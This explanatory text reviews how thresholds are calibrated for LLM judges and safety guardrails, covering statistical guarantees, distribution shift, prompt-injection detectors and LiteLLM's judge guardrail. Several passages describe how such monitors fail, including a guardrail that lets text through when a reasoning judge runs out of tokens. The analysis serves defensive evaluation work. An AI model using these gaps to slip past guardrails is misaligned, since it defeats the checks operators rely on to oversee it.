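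The guarantee claimed for SCOPE does not hold in general. If a judge is wrong 11% of the time regardless of its score, no threshold can bring the error down to 10%, so SCOPE should accept nothing. But there is a 31% chance that the judge's ten most confident verdicts in the calibration data are all correct, which is enough for SCOPE to choose a threshold. The verdicts it then accepts are wrong 11% of the time. The proof treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases, although only the calibration cases determine the threshold. The experiments are still useful evidence that the method works on average with informative scores and 1,000 labelled cases. But because the average errors were so close to 10%, many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

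### "Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain"

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad used Clopper–Pearson bounds to set thresholds for judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct. The score is the entropy of the judge's probabilities for "True" and "False". If the entropy is above the threshold, the judge retrieves three web search results and tries again, with a second threshold for the new verdict. If the entropy is above that threshold too, the judge abstains.

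The results below are averages over 100 splits, with Qwen3 8B judging its own answers. The last column shows how many cases the judge could decide after a correction for the number of thresholds tried.

| Test set | Target error | Achieved error | Cases judged | Cases judged, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 5% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 8% | 63% | 1% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 16% | 100% | 93% |
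| HotpotQA | 10% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 20% | 18% | 74% | 30% |

The correction matters because the bound is valid for a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but not for the best pair found in a search. The main results come from searching every pair, up to a million with 1,000 calibration cases. Badshah and colleagues recommend the uncorrected version because its average error stayed within the target in every test. They also note that neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, which makes the correction much stricter than necessary. An operator who needs a formal guarantee could choose from a few pairs listed in advance.

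Web search let the judge decide far more cases than checking its own verdict did. At the 20% target on HotpotQA, the judge decided 5% of cases without search, 7% when it also checked its own verdict, and 74% with search. Fine-tuning an adapter to predict whether the verdict was correct gave a better score, which raised the share of cases decided from 4% to 44% at the 10% target.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels. In the main experiments, another language model labeled each answer by whether it matched the reference answer. With these labels, a Qwen3 14B judge could decide 56% of cases on the Natural Questions set at a 15% target. It could decide none when the labels were based on exact wording instead, probably because many correct answers then counted as wrong.

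### When higher confidence does not mean lower error

Jin and colleagues found that judges often agree with people no more at high confidence than at slightly lower confidence. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that fixed-sequence testing remains valid in that case. However, it may stop too early. Suppose the 50 most confident verdicts include 10 errors and the next 950 include 20. Accepting all 1,000 would give an error rate of 3%, but the procedure stops at the most confident verdicts, where the error rate is 20%, and accepts nothing. The FPR, by contrast, can never fall as the threshold is lowered, so stopping at the first failure loses nothing when the procedure controls the FPR.

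To order the cases better, Jin and colleagues trained a small neural network for each judge and dataset. Its inputs are the probabilities the judge gives for the same pair of answers after seeing different examples of human preferences. They trained the network to score cases where the judge agrees with people higher than cases where it does not, by a margin that adapts during training. With Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the network's scores had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the judge's own probability.

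They then set a target of 85% agreement with people, with 90% confidence, and used 500 calibration cases. Llama 3 8B judged the cases where its confidence was high and passed the rest to Qwen2.5 72B and then GPT-OSS 120B. They report in how many of 1,000 splits agreement on the test cases reached 85%, rather than the average error.

| Dataset | Learned score: cases judged | Learned score: target met | Judge's probability: cases judged | Judge's probability: target met |
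|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 38.4% | 94.8% | 37.6% | 86.9% |
| HH-RLHF | 36.9% | 51.6% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.4% | 92.7% | 56.2% | 87.1% |
| TL;DR | 47.6% | 79.2% | 43.8% | 74.9% |

The learned score met the target more often on every dataset, but it met it in at least 90% of splits on only two of the four. Noise in the test cases explains some of the shortfall, since a judge with a true agreement of exactly 85% would miss the target about half the time. Noise can't explain a success rate of zero, and neither can poor ordering, because a valid test limits the error in any order. The chain of judges is a possible cause, because later judges receive only the cases that were difficult for earlier ones, and a threshold set on all cases may not hold for those.

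### Changed inputs and changed models

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold for a guardrail based on text similarity raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new tasks with different templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns of the same problem when operators apply thresholds set on curated prompts to real chatbot traffic.

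Resetting the threshold helps only if the score still separates positive cases from negative ones. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. It set thresholds at 1% FPR and then applied them to other datasets. A language model judge still separated attacks from harmless text, so it needed only a new threshold. But ProtectAI-v2, a smaller detector, gave harmless documents such high scores that a 1% FPR required a threshold of 1.0, where it missed more than 98% of attacks.

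A threshold with a large safety margin can still meet its error target when the data change somewhat. In *CARE* (2026), a system for checking medical summaries, thresholds set on one dataset and applied to another kept the error within a 15% target in 19 of 20 cases, because their original error was well below the target. A 1% FPR target leaves much less room for such a margin.

If only the mix of case types changes, reweighting the calibration data can help. When *Available Guardrails* (2026) raised the share of requests outside a classifier's scope to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored it to 93.5%, but the system could then decide only 45.5% of cases. If the correct labels for the same inputs change, the operator needs new labels, because reweighting can't correct for that.

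Monitoring the scores without labels is unlikely to reveal a small rise in the FPR. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores of a safety classifier with earlier ones and detected 86.8% of the changes tested, but most of those changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones. The monitor measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the recent and earlier scores. A rise in the FPR from 1% to 3% may widen this gap by only 2 percentage points, while chance produces a gap of about 12 points between two sets of 100 scores. When harm is rare, counting alarms is more sensitive, because 1,000 messages would produce about 30 alarms instead of 10. Someone would still have to read a sample of the alarms to tell whether the increase came from false positives or from more harmful messages.

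Replacing or updating the judge model also invalidates the threshold. Badshah and colleagues recommend recalibrating after any change to the judge, the task or the model being judged. Changes in search results may matter less. When the researchers repeated their searches after three months, most of the top results were different, but the error stayed within the target.

### Missing scores

A threshold also works only if the judge returns a score. In Leong's test with a 16-token limit, three models used the whole limit on hidden reasoning, so every case got the default score. With a 500-token limit, the same models returned a score for at least 99 of the 100 prompts and separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly.

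Leong's software recorded missing scores as 1.0, meaning unsafe, which made several models appear to flag everything. Missing scores then act like a tie at the top of the scale. If more than 1% of harmless messages get no score, no threshold that flags anything can keep the FPR at or below 1%. If missing scores are instead recorded as safe, they act like a tie at the bottom, and recall can't exceed the share of harmful messages that get a score. At the 16-token limit, software with this default would have let every harmful prompt through. Leong estimates that o3 needs a limit of about 164 tokens to return a score for 90% of the harmful prompts with an attack string.

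### A judge-based guardrail in practice

The documentation for LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* shows how these choices look to an operator. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to models from many providers, and its guardrail asks a judge to state a score from 0 to 100 for each criterion, such as helpfulness or tone. The guardrail combines these into a weighted overall score. Higher scores are better here, so it blocks text that scores below the threshold. The operator can set any threshold from 0 to 100, and the default is 80.

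The documentation has no instructions for setting the threshold on labelled cases and no guaranteed error rate. With a single criterion, the default threshold of 80 is one of the round scores that models produce disproportionately often. A score of exactly 80 passes, so raising the threshold to 81 would block every response that scored 80. Using several weighted criteria allows a larger number of distinct overall scores.

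If the judge call fails or the reply is unreadable, the guardrail lets the text through and records the failure. A reasoning judge that runs out of tokens could therefore disable the guardrail, though the operator can count the recorded failures. The product can also log scores without blocking anything. An operator could run it this way first, have people label a sample of the logged cases, and use the labels to choose the threshold.
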